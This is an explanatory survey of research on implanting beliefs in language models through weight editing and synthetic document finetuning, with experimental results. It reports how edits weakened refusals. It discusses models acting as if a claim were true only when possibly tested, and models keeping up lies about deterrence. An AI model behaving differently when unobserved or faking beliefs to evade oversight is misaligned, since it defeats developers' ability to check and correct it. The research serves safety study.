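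To test an edit, researchers need correct answers to compare with the model's, and these are hard to get. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate. Few people know what probability it should then assign to the animal being venomous, and experts may disagree. Some test questions are also too vague to have a right answer. One editing dataset, for example, labels the statement "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false.

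Most tests measure how well a method turns a true answer into a false one. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this is easier than correcting a model's mistakes. High scores may therefore overstate how well a method fixes errors, although they are more relevant to a developer who wants to implant errors.

The last group of problems concerns whether a language model has beliefs of its own. It learns from the writing of many people who disagree with one another, and it may have learned to predict what each kind of speaker would say without holding any view itself. If so, an edit might change the beliefs of only one simulated speaker, and the old belief could return whenever the context suggested a different speaker. Hase and colleagues note that training on human ratings pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers, which may give them beliefs of their own, but nobody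 knows how strong this effect is. When an edit fails to carry over to a new context, the cause could be the editing method, the model's general inability to stay consistent, or its tendency to imitate different authors.

A model may also have no mechanism for revising its beliefs. In pretraining it predicts a fixed collection of text and never has to update its view of the world as new information arrives. An edit that adjusts its weights until it gives a new answer is more training of the same kind, so there is little reason to expect the model to revise a belief rationally. Hase and colleagues mention one piece of contrary evidence, that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable during training.

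It is also unclear how to edit the strength of a belief. A model could express 80% confidence in a name by giving it a probability of 0.8 as the next word, or by writing "I am 80% sure" after it, and changing one might not change the other. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model's word probabilities don't measure the strength of its beliefs, because they are not probabilities that a claim is true.

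### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues addressed the shortage of correct answers by building a small artificial world in which they could calculate them. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some depend on others, so that where a person studied affected their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of text covering 100,000 facts and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch. The model memorized more than 90% of the facts.

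They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to serve as the ideal reasoner. This statistical model starts from the evidence in the text and uses the rules of probability theory to update its probabilities when given a new fact. To find a person's likely occupation, it averaged over the places where the person might have studied, as in the athlete example.

The researchers made 5,000 test edits by fine-tuning a small part of the language model's weights, a method that performs about as well as leading weight-editing techniques. The edited model always gave the new answer to the edited question, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a second question about the same person, accuracy on that question fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. The average gap between the model's probabilities and the ideal reasoner's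 rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

The fall most likely happened because the model's answer didn't change when the correct answer did. For example, one edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the artificial world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's answer stayed the same. The model also didn't classify the edited sentence as true, even though it now completed the sentence with the new answer.

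The edits did not cause all of this. The model's probabilities already broke basic rules of logic before the edits, and Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better. The experiment is good evidence that an edit can change a model's answer without changing its belief, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in current models, which are thousands of times larger. It is also less relevant to document training, because documents can state the consequences that a single edit leaves the model to infer.

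### A bundle of tendencies

Another way to put the objection is that models have no clear-cut beliefs, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. A model may tend to state a claim in one setting, calculate with it in another and deny it in a third, like the model that used a false law of gravity and then called it false. On this view, the question of what the model really believes may have no answer, and an edit strengthens some tendencies and not others.

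People can be in a similar condition, which philosophers call in-between belief. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that such cases favour treating belief as a set of dispositions rather than a stored representation. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues that his account doesn't succeed. Unstable beliefs seem to be more common in models than in people. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) found that models could be argued out of even very basic claims in some conversations, although newer models maintained them for longer.

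It can also be hard to tell whether a model believes something or is playing a part. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini instructions before a conversation saying that it was a different model, called Qwen. Gemini was very difficult to talk out of this identity, though convincing evidence could do it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In less plausible scenarios, such as one about a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, Gemini almost always gave up the role once it was told it could stop. The researchers suggest that a plausible prompt may change what a model believes, while an implausible one only gets it to play a role.

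### Whether graded belief is enough

One reply is that safety doesn't require a model to have clearly defined beliefs. People are inconsistent too, and knowing what they believe is still useful. If a model acts on a claim reliably enough, a developer can predict what it will do, whichever theory of belief is right. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) adds that almost all the theories it considers, including representationalism, suggest that agents built on language models can have beliefs.

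Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this reply in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. From some of these responses they inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the rest.

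For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often they ranked cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them.

This is close to a numerical version of Dennett's test, and it weakens the case for the bundle view, at least for capable models on questions like these. It also offers a way to avoid the problem with word probabilities, since researchers can infer the strength of a belief from many responses. But the models formed these beliefs themselves, from the case they were given. A belief that a developer implants may be less consistent if it conflicts with the rest of the model's knowledge. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs changed meaningfully as models reasoned, so two copies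 of the same model can end up with different beliefs. An edit to the weights reaches every copy, but some copies may abandon the implanted belief as they reason.

The reply works best when a developer cares about average behaviour. It is weaker against an attacker, who needs only one failure. Suppose a model gives an implanted wrong answer to 95% of the phrasings of a question about a poison. That would mislead most people who ask once. But someone who tried 20 phrasings would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting the true answer at least once, if the phrasings succeed or fail independently. The attacker would still have to recognize which answer was right.

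It is also difficult when the model's goals are unknown. Observers can infer what an animal believes from what it does because they have a good idea of what it wants. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows nearly as much about what language models want, if they want anything. This makes it hard to tell a deterred agent from a well-meaning one. Asking the agent doesn't resolve this, because a model that is keeping up a lie will lie about this too. Agents are still easier to study than chatbots, because they take actions that can contradict their words.

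The most serious problem with judging a model's beliefs by its behaviour is that two interpretations can fit the results of every experiment. The model may believe a claim, or it may act as if the claim were true whenever it might be in a test. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can fit equally well and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Developers still need to tell these two apart, because they predict different behaviour once the model is sure that nobody is testing it. Developers therefore have a practical reason to look for an internal difference, even if having a belief doesn't require one. Smith and colleagues note that fine-tuning a known belief into the model doesn't remove this need, because researchers still have to find out whether the model came to believe it.

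## Experiments that rewrite single facts in the weights

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the weight-editing method that most later work builds on. Its experiments mainly used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes it at each word separately. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find out which parts matter when a model recalls a fact. This technique runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

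In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model give a wrong answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the activations at one layer and one word to their values from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information the model needed.

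Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer's activations at the end of the subject's name recovered as much as 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward parts had a much larger effect than the attention parts. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward parts in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

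### The edit itself

A feed-forward part contains two matrices. The first produces a list of numbers called a key, and the second turns the key into another list called a value. The layer then adds the value to the model's running representation of the text. ROME treats the key as identifying the subject and the value as holding facts about it. To edit a fact, the developer changes the second matrix so that the same key produces a different value.

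ROME gets the key by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the results. It then searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer. The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating the subject as the same kind of thing. Only after this does ROME change any weights, using the formula

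Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the layer's second matrix before the edit, and Ŵ is the same matrix afterwards.
- k\* is the subject's key and v\* is the new value. Both are columns of numbers.
- C summarizes which directions ordinary keys use most. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text, by multiplying a matrix of many keys by its own transpose. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
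- The raised ᵀ, for transpose, turns a column into a row.
- Λ is a column that gives the direction of the change. It is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly.

A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. Such an edit can only shift the layer's outputs along the direction Λ, by an amount that depends on the key.

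### A two-dimensional example

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but a key with two is enough to show the main difficulty. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The key to edit is (1, 0) and its new value is (0, 2). Then Λ is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
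|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1), a key with no overlap | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related key | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) |

The related key overlaps with the edited one by 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, so its output receives 0.8 of the change, or (−0.8, 1.6). The output therefore moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 2.2).

Suppose the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and (0.8, 0.6) is the key for another physicist, Robert Millikan. Millikan's output moves most of the way with Pierre Curie's, although nothing about Millikan should have changed. Now suppose (0, 1) is the key for Marie Curie. A question about her husband's field should get a new answer, but the edit doesn't change what the layer retrieves for her name. How much an edit changes the output for another key depends on how similar the two keys are, which need not match how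 the facts depend on one another. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise proposes that an edit affects other facts mainly because of correlations between the model's internal representations.

In practice C is not the identity, and C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily, which helps limit the effect on other facts. When Meng and colleagues made the Curie edit with ROME, the model still described Millikan as an astronomer, whereas after the same edit with two earlier methods it described him as a medical scientist.

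### What ROME achieved

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. They counted an edit as successful if it made the false answer more probable than the true one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on essentially all of the edited statements and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

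This measure of success is lenient, since a model that gave the false answer a probability of 2% and the true one 1% would pass. The edits did much better than that on the statements themselves, where the false answer led by an average of 98 percentage points, but the average lead fell to 63 points on paraphrases.

The change could spread to related facts. After an edit moved Pierre Curie's career to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine and worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister. Both details fit a career in medicine, but the edit hadn't mentioned them and they are false. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts with no basis in evidence.

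ROME changes one fact at a time and in only one direction. Editing the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark doesn't change what the model says when the prompt starts from Seattle. The example above suggests this is because "Seattle" and "the Space Needle" have different keys.

### Editing thousands of facts

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, a method developed from ROME that inserts many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the edited key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total squared error across both the new facts and the old ones the model should keep. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers so that no single layer has to change much.

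Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The edits succeeded on 98.9% of the statements and 88.6% of paraphrases, but accuracy on questions about similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. When they applied ROME to one fact after another, it began to deteriorate at 32 edits and by 10,000 scored about 50% on all three measures, which is what guessing would give because each measure compares two answers. Like ROME, MEMIT edits a fact in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

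Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to protect existing knowledge more strictly. They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and found the directions in which these keys have almost no component, known as the null space. AlphaEdit multiplies each proposed change Δ by a matrix P that keeps only those directions. If K₀ is the matrix of protected keys, then ΔPK₀ = 0, so the edit doesn't change the layer's output for any protected key.

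In the two-dimensional example, suppose the developer wants to keep the output for (0.8, 0.6) unchanged. The edit can then act only along the perpendicular direction, (0.6, −0.8). It can still send (1, 0) to (0, 2), but it moves the output for (0, 1), which the original edit didn't touch, to about (1.33, −1.67). If the developer protects (0, 1) as well, no edit is possible, because any change to the matrix that preserves both outputs preserves every output. A real layer has far more dimensions, so the developer can protect many more independent directions, but their number is still limited.

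After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited statements, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But accuracy on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, which evidently wasn't enough to protect the facts closest to the edits.

### Whether the consequences follow

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) test whether a model draws the right conclusions from an edit, which none of the scores above measures. They call the further changes an edit should cause its ripple effects. In one example, they give the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, and use six kinds of question to check what happened to related facts.

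| Question after the edit | What the answer should be |
|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, since Prince founded it |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe, since this is Prince's full name |
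| Who is Prince's other sibling? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only successful edits and only questions for which the model could recall the original facts. Average accuracy still ranged from 38% to 66%. The models did well when a question used another name for the same subject, but much worse on most other kinds of question. Questions that required a logical step were especially hard for well-known subjects, which have more facts connected to them. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Larger models did better overall. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalization as the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

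In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model avoided answering in 45%, produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%, and gave its original answer in 20.5%. The edits had usually disturbed the related knowledge without correcting it. In the artificial-world experiment described earlier, by contrast, the dependent answers mostly seemed to stay the same.

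Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than ROME by 29 percentage points on the LLaMA model and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. This is probably because the model can consult the prompt throughout its answer, whereas a ROME edit acts mainly when the model processes the edited subject. Prompted facts are still shallow in that models tend to drop them when someone questions them. Working out a claim's consequences and holding on to it under challenge are therefore separate abilities that need separate tests.

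### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

ROME is based on the assumption that a developer should find where the model stores a fact and edit it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. They used causal tracing to measure how much information each layer carried about each fact, then edited the fact at various layers and compared the results.

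Tracing results were almost unrelated to how well edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Every layer tested except the last gave an average success score above 96%.

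Meng and colleagues had found that edits worked best in the same middle layers that tracing identified, but they had compared averages over many facts. Both results can be true, because the middle layers are a good default for editing even though tracing a particular fact doesn't help a developer improve on that default.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override information from others. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the developer found or removed the original fact. They also tried suppressing the true answer without supplying a new one, which is closer to what a developer would want for dangerous knowledge. Tracing was hardly more useful for that task. The experiments covered short English statements and models with up to six billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

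*Dynamic Weight Grafting* copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original to see which ones are enough to reproduce a newly learned fact. It identifies two pathways. In one, the model adds the information while it reads the name of a person or thing. In the other, it retrieves the information just before it answers, using attention and the feed-forward parts of the final layers. Some facts needed both pathways, and for others either one was enough.

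ROME intervenes at the name. If the model can also retrieve a fact just before answering, blocking only retrieval at the name might leave this second pathway working. However, the grafting results concern facts learned in fine-tuning, and facts learned in pretraining may follow different pathways.

### Loss of general ability

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when GPT-J was edited one fact at a time, its accuracy on similar subjects declined steadily as the edits accumulated. The model also forgot some of its earlier edits, though just over a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME. Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 edits with methods older than AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B's scores on six tests of general language ability were approaching zero. With AlphaEdit, the scores held up through 3,000 edits.

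However, AlphaEdit's protection has a limit. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main editing results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. On all four models they tested at this scale, the success rate fell from at least 97% after 2,000 edits to about 49% after 5,000. They suggest that the edits may have used up the null space. GPT-J was back at 98% by 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether it had recovered or the evaluation was at fault. Llama 3 8B also lost much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

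The method worked on a small Qwen2.5 model but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because their layers are not structured the way AlphaEdit assumes. Even on the original models, Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited versions often wrote incoherent text while passing the standard tests, which only compare the probabilities of two answers. A bug in the published code may be partly responsible.

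A limit of a few thousand edits could make it impossible to overwrite a whole field of dangerous knowledge, though it hardly matters for correcting a few outdated facts.

### Loss of safety

Edits unrelated to safety can also weaken a model's refusals. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited harmless CounterFact statements into a version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse harmful requests, then asked it malicious questions. The unedited model gave unsafe answers to 12.3% of them. The figure was the same after 500 edits with AlphaEdit, but 21.0% after 2,000. After 2,500 it was 17.9%, possibly because the model had become less capable overall and so less able to give harmful answers.

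Harmless edits had a moderate effect on the model's safety, and harmful edits had a much larger one. When 5% of 1,000 edits taught the model to answer malicious questions affirmatively, the rate of unsafe answers with AlphaEdit rose from 14.0% to 45.0%.

Their remedy, also called SAME, first gives the model malicious questions with two instructions, one to refuse if the question is harmful and the other saying that it must respond. Comparing the activations in the two cases yields a direction from compliance towards refusal. SAME nudges both the new value and the weight change in this direction. It also extends AlphaEdit's protected keys to include malicious questions that the model already answers safely.

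With harmless edits, SAME kept the rate of unsafe answers lower than the other methods at every number of edits tested, up to 2,500. When 20% of the edits were malicious, the rate on Llama 3 8B was 31.7% with SAME, much lower than the 54.1% with AlphaEdit but still well above the unedited model's rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAME may not stop someone inserting false medical advice, because it works by detecting malicious content and such an edit looks harmless.

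SAME protects the model's refusals while the developer changes its facts. Because these edits can damage output controls, the developer would still have to maintain and retest those controls.

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues used ROME and other methods to change how models act in particular moral scenarios or judge particular acts. These edits could also shift a model's moral judgements more broadly, for better or worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on narrow examples can have similar side effects.

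### What one changed answer shows about belief

An edit that changes one answer shows that the altered weights can control that answer. If the answers to paraphrased questions also change, the control doesn't depend on the exact wording. But a model could pass both tests by learning only to connect a name with a new word, without relying on the new claim anywhere else. The working definition of belief requires that wider reliance, so the informative tests cover things the edit didn't mention.

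Suppose a developer wants to deter an agent from misusing files, and edits it to answer "yes" when asked whether the company logs its actions. When the agent later considers copying a file, nothing in its task may mention logging, so the edit may never be triggered. A perfect score on the direct question would therefore be very weak evidence that the agent will be deterred.

Poor results on ripple effects show that these methods often fail to change enough of what depends on a fact, not that models have no beliefs to change. Most of the tests used small models that answered without reasoning at length. A model that reasons first might work out more of an edit's consequences, or it might reject the new claim because it conflicts with everything else the model has learned. These results are also weak evidence about training on documents, which Slocum and colleagues found to implant facts much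 more deeply than AlphaEdit did.

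## Experiments that implant facts by training on documents

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the training text states many of the implanted fact's consequences, which the model would have to infer after a weight edit. Slocum and colleagues tested SDF in detail in October 2025, using a procedure based on Wang and colleagues' work, and compared it with prompting and with AlphaEdit.

### Writing the documents

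The procedure starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. In its description, an invented researcher discovered the effect in 2018, brain scans explain it, and a Swiss hedge fund used it to improve its predictions by 23%.

These details make the claim more believable and settle questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of the year might have to change, and the developer can specify in the description whether it does. Hase and colleagues counted such gaps among the open problems of model editing. In SDF, the developer fills them by inventing answers.

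A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and then critiques and revises each one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adapted this procedure to teach a model about its own outputs. Starting from 11 key facts, it generated 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, or 33,000 ideas in total, and then between one and ten documents per idea.

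Without guidance, the model that writes the synthetic documents tends to repeat itself. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests the alignment of AI models, found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its documents. It then began giving the writing model a list of things to avoid and randomly generated names to use.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model already trained as an assistant, on the mixture. The model learned to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining, and never practised answering questions about the fact.

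### The web pages and the tag

If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by expecting any text to be about baking. It then brings up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. For example, one false fact concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and a model trained only on the synthetic documents might mention the drug when asked for advice about a career in healthcare policy. Cloud and Slocum's *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025) describes a plan to use such models for practice in auditing, which failed because this tendency made the implanted facts too easy to find.

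The web pages reduce the problem by making half of the training text about other things. The researchers put the tag, a short marker, at the start of every synthetic document but not the web pages. They don't train the model to produce the tag, only to predict what follows it. The model can therefore learn that tagged texts are about baking without learning to expect baking elsewhere. It still absorbs the content of the documents.

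Slocum and colleagues found that the two measures worked best together. Even with both, the models still mentioned the subject of the implanted fact somewhat more often than the original model did. When asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, they often mentioned it, probably because the synthetic documents used words such as "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do.

### What makes the documents effective

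Implanting a belief usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims. The variety of the documents also mattered. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that required it to apply the fact.

The researchers had Claude revise a set of poor documents with different aims. Making the documents agree with the description and support the claim more directly helped a great deal, while making them look more authentic helped little.

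The size of the change to the weights doesn't seem to explain the method's success either. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights instead of adjusting all the existing ones. Even when they restricted these additions to rank one, the kind of change ROME makes, the model came to believe the claims strongly after ten passes through the documents, though one pass was not enough.

### Twenty-four false facts

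Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts into four classes according to how strongly each one conflicts with what the model already knows.

| Class | Number of facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad government in December 2024 failed | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
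| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

The knowledge cutoff is the date when the model's training data ends. Results for events after the cutoff are weak evidence about overriding a belief. The original model also often favored the false versions, because the true events were surprising.

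A developer can partly predict which facts training will implant successfully. Before any training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most of the later tests. The model's own ratings of how plausible the claims were gave a weaker prediction.

For the comparison with AlphaEdit, the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence claims that link a subject to an object. A short subject can be too vague, as in "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%", which doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer one gives AlphaEdit a less precise internal representation to edit. Making many more edits for each claim did not help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for short facts, but most safety uses would also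 involve claims that take more than a sentence to state.

### Using the fact and defending it

Three tests checked whether a model uses an implanted fact, and three checked whether it keeps the fact under pressure. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer matched the false world or the real one.

| Test | What the model had to do | Prompting | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Complete a practical task, such as writing code, in which the fact matters | Usually used the fact | Usually used the fact, except for egregious ones |
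| Causal implications | Answer a question about a consequence, with no mention of the fact | Used the fact | Used the fact |
| Fermi estimates | Make a rough calculation of a quantity that the fact would affect | Used the fact | Used the fact |
| Instruction to doubt | Answer after a warning that its recent training was false | Large drop | Slight drop |
| Critique | Find what is false in a text that supports the fact | Often rejected the fact | Kept all but the least plausible facts |
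| Debate | Defend its answer for four turns against Claude 4 Sonnet | Often gave up the fact | Kept most facts |

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one detail of a story without the rest.

The Kansas claim shows the difference between prompting and SDF. Kansas voters actually rejected the amendment. After the instruction to doubt, the prompted model reported this correctly, but the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers asked the document-trained model to find the error in a text supporting the claim, it raised a minor objection about the status of a six-week abortion ban and then restated that the amendment had passed.

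The documents were all in English, but the models gave the implanted answers just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

Some of these tests are less demanding than they sound. In the Kansas debate, the opponent argued that a narrow win was a weak basis for such a rapid change in the law, but never told the document-trained model that voters had rejected the amendment. The model had to defend its story against charges of inconsistency, which is easier than defending it against the official result.

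The Fermi estimates have a similar weakness. In one example, the researchers asked for the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The document-trained model mentioned the Fibonacci research as a reason for the programmes' popularity, then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students by the cost of tuition. Nothing in its answer connects these numbers to the false fact. The answer shows that the model brings up the fact in a related context, but not that the model reasons from it. In other cases the false fact did affect the estimate. For instance, models that believed in the inverse-cube law changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

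The researchers left out answers that the judge marked as ambiguous, which also affects the reported rates. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 48 fit the false fact, 12 fit the true one and 40 are ambiguous. The reported rate is 48 ÷ 60, or 80%, although fewer than half of the answers clearly used the false fact. The judge's instructions also differed between tests. When an answer didn't mention the false fact, the judge generally counted it as fitting the real world if the question was about a consequence, but as ambiguous if it asked for a Fermi estimate. The scores on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

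### Giving the model longer to think

A model might believe an implanted fact only until it thinks carefully. Slocum and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They implanted six facts and varied how much the model reasoned in four ways:

- They asked for between 0 and 30 steps of reasoning.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis.
- They told it to think for a given time, from five seconds to a full working day.
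- They forced its reasoning to an exact length, by cutting it off or preventing it from stopping.

In every case the model was told to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other facts. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts. The model switched between the implanted fact and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the true fact if the implanted one was egregious, and to the implanted one if that was plausible.

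The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, because the model had begun to repeat itself. The result is good evidence that a few minutes of reflection by this kind of model doesn't undo the training, but weak evidence about an agent that works on a problem for hours and checks its conclusions against what it finds. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the models may never have learned to use extra thinking time to question their beliefs. Later training could teach them to, though it might not if the skill is of little use in most tasks.

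Across several families of models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with model size. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, showed especially strong belief, although the researchers had to train it on synthetic conversations instead of documents. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

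### Where implanted facts fail

Implanted beliefs in egregious falsehoods were fragile. When Slocum and colleagues showed the models full descriptions of the false world and the real one and asked which was more likely, the models mostly rejected these falsehoods. Adding a persuasive prompt on top of the document training weakened the models' belief in them.

As in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, a model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used it in physics problems. But when the researchers asked the model to criticize a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. One likely explanation is that the model could solve the problems with the formula from the documents, but to criticize the text it had to compare that formula with everything else it knew about physics, most of which the documents had not changed.

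A belief like this would be of limited use as a safeguard, because a user who suspected an error could paste the model's answer back and ask what was wrong with it. The model was also better at finding errors when the researchers attributed the text to a different model.

According to Smith and colleagues, whether a belief changes with context probably depends more on its subject than on how the model acquired it. If so, a developer who succeeded in implanting a belief about Roman concrete would learn little about whether the same method would work for a belief about the model's own developers.

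Belief in even plausible implanted facts fell substantially when Slocum and colleagues placed the models in a simulated agent setting and gave them a web search result describing the real world. But a false search result had a comparable effect on the original model, which knew the truth. The fall therefore reflects how readily these models accept search results more than how shallow the implanted beliefs were. This is still a problem for developers, because an agent with web access can lose an implanted belief by looking it up.

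### Telling the model that the documents are false

Kulveit compared models to readers of *Pravda* and suggested that a model might recognize synthetic documents and learn to repeat their claims without believing them. Slocum and colleagues tested parts of this idea.

The researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post in which Wang and colleagues introduced the technique, then implanted false facts as usual. This extra training made no difference. They then added a notice to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even when it listed the specific errors. The original Llama model also identified most of the documents as machine-written when asked, but it still learned from them.

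The method failed completely when the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to *pretend* that the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of Kulveit's objection, at least for models of this generation, because the models learned a document's contents even when they recognized it as fake. But the experiment with pretending shows how the method could fail in a more capable model. If such a model treated the documents as a role to play without being told to, it might learn to act as if they were true without believing them.

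Another experiment suggests that the document-trained models were not just pretending to believe the implanted facts. In scenarios where giving the false answer would cause harm, a model that had only been told to pretend often stopped pretending, whereas document-trained models kept giving the implanted answer more often for subtle facts and for events before the cutoff.

### One model for any fact

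SDF requires a new training run for each set of facts. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a single model to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. Unlike the tag described above, this one contains the fact itself.

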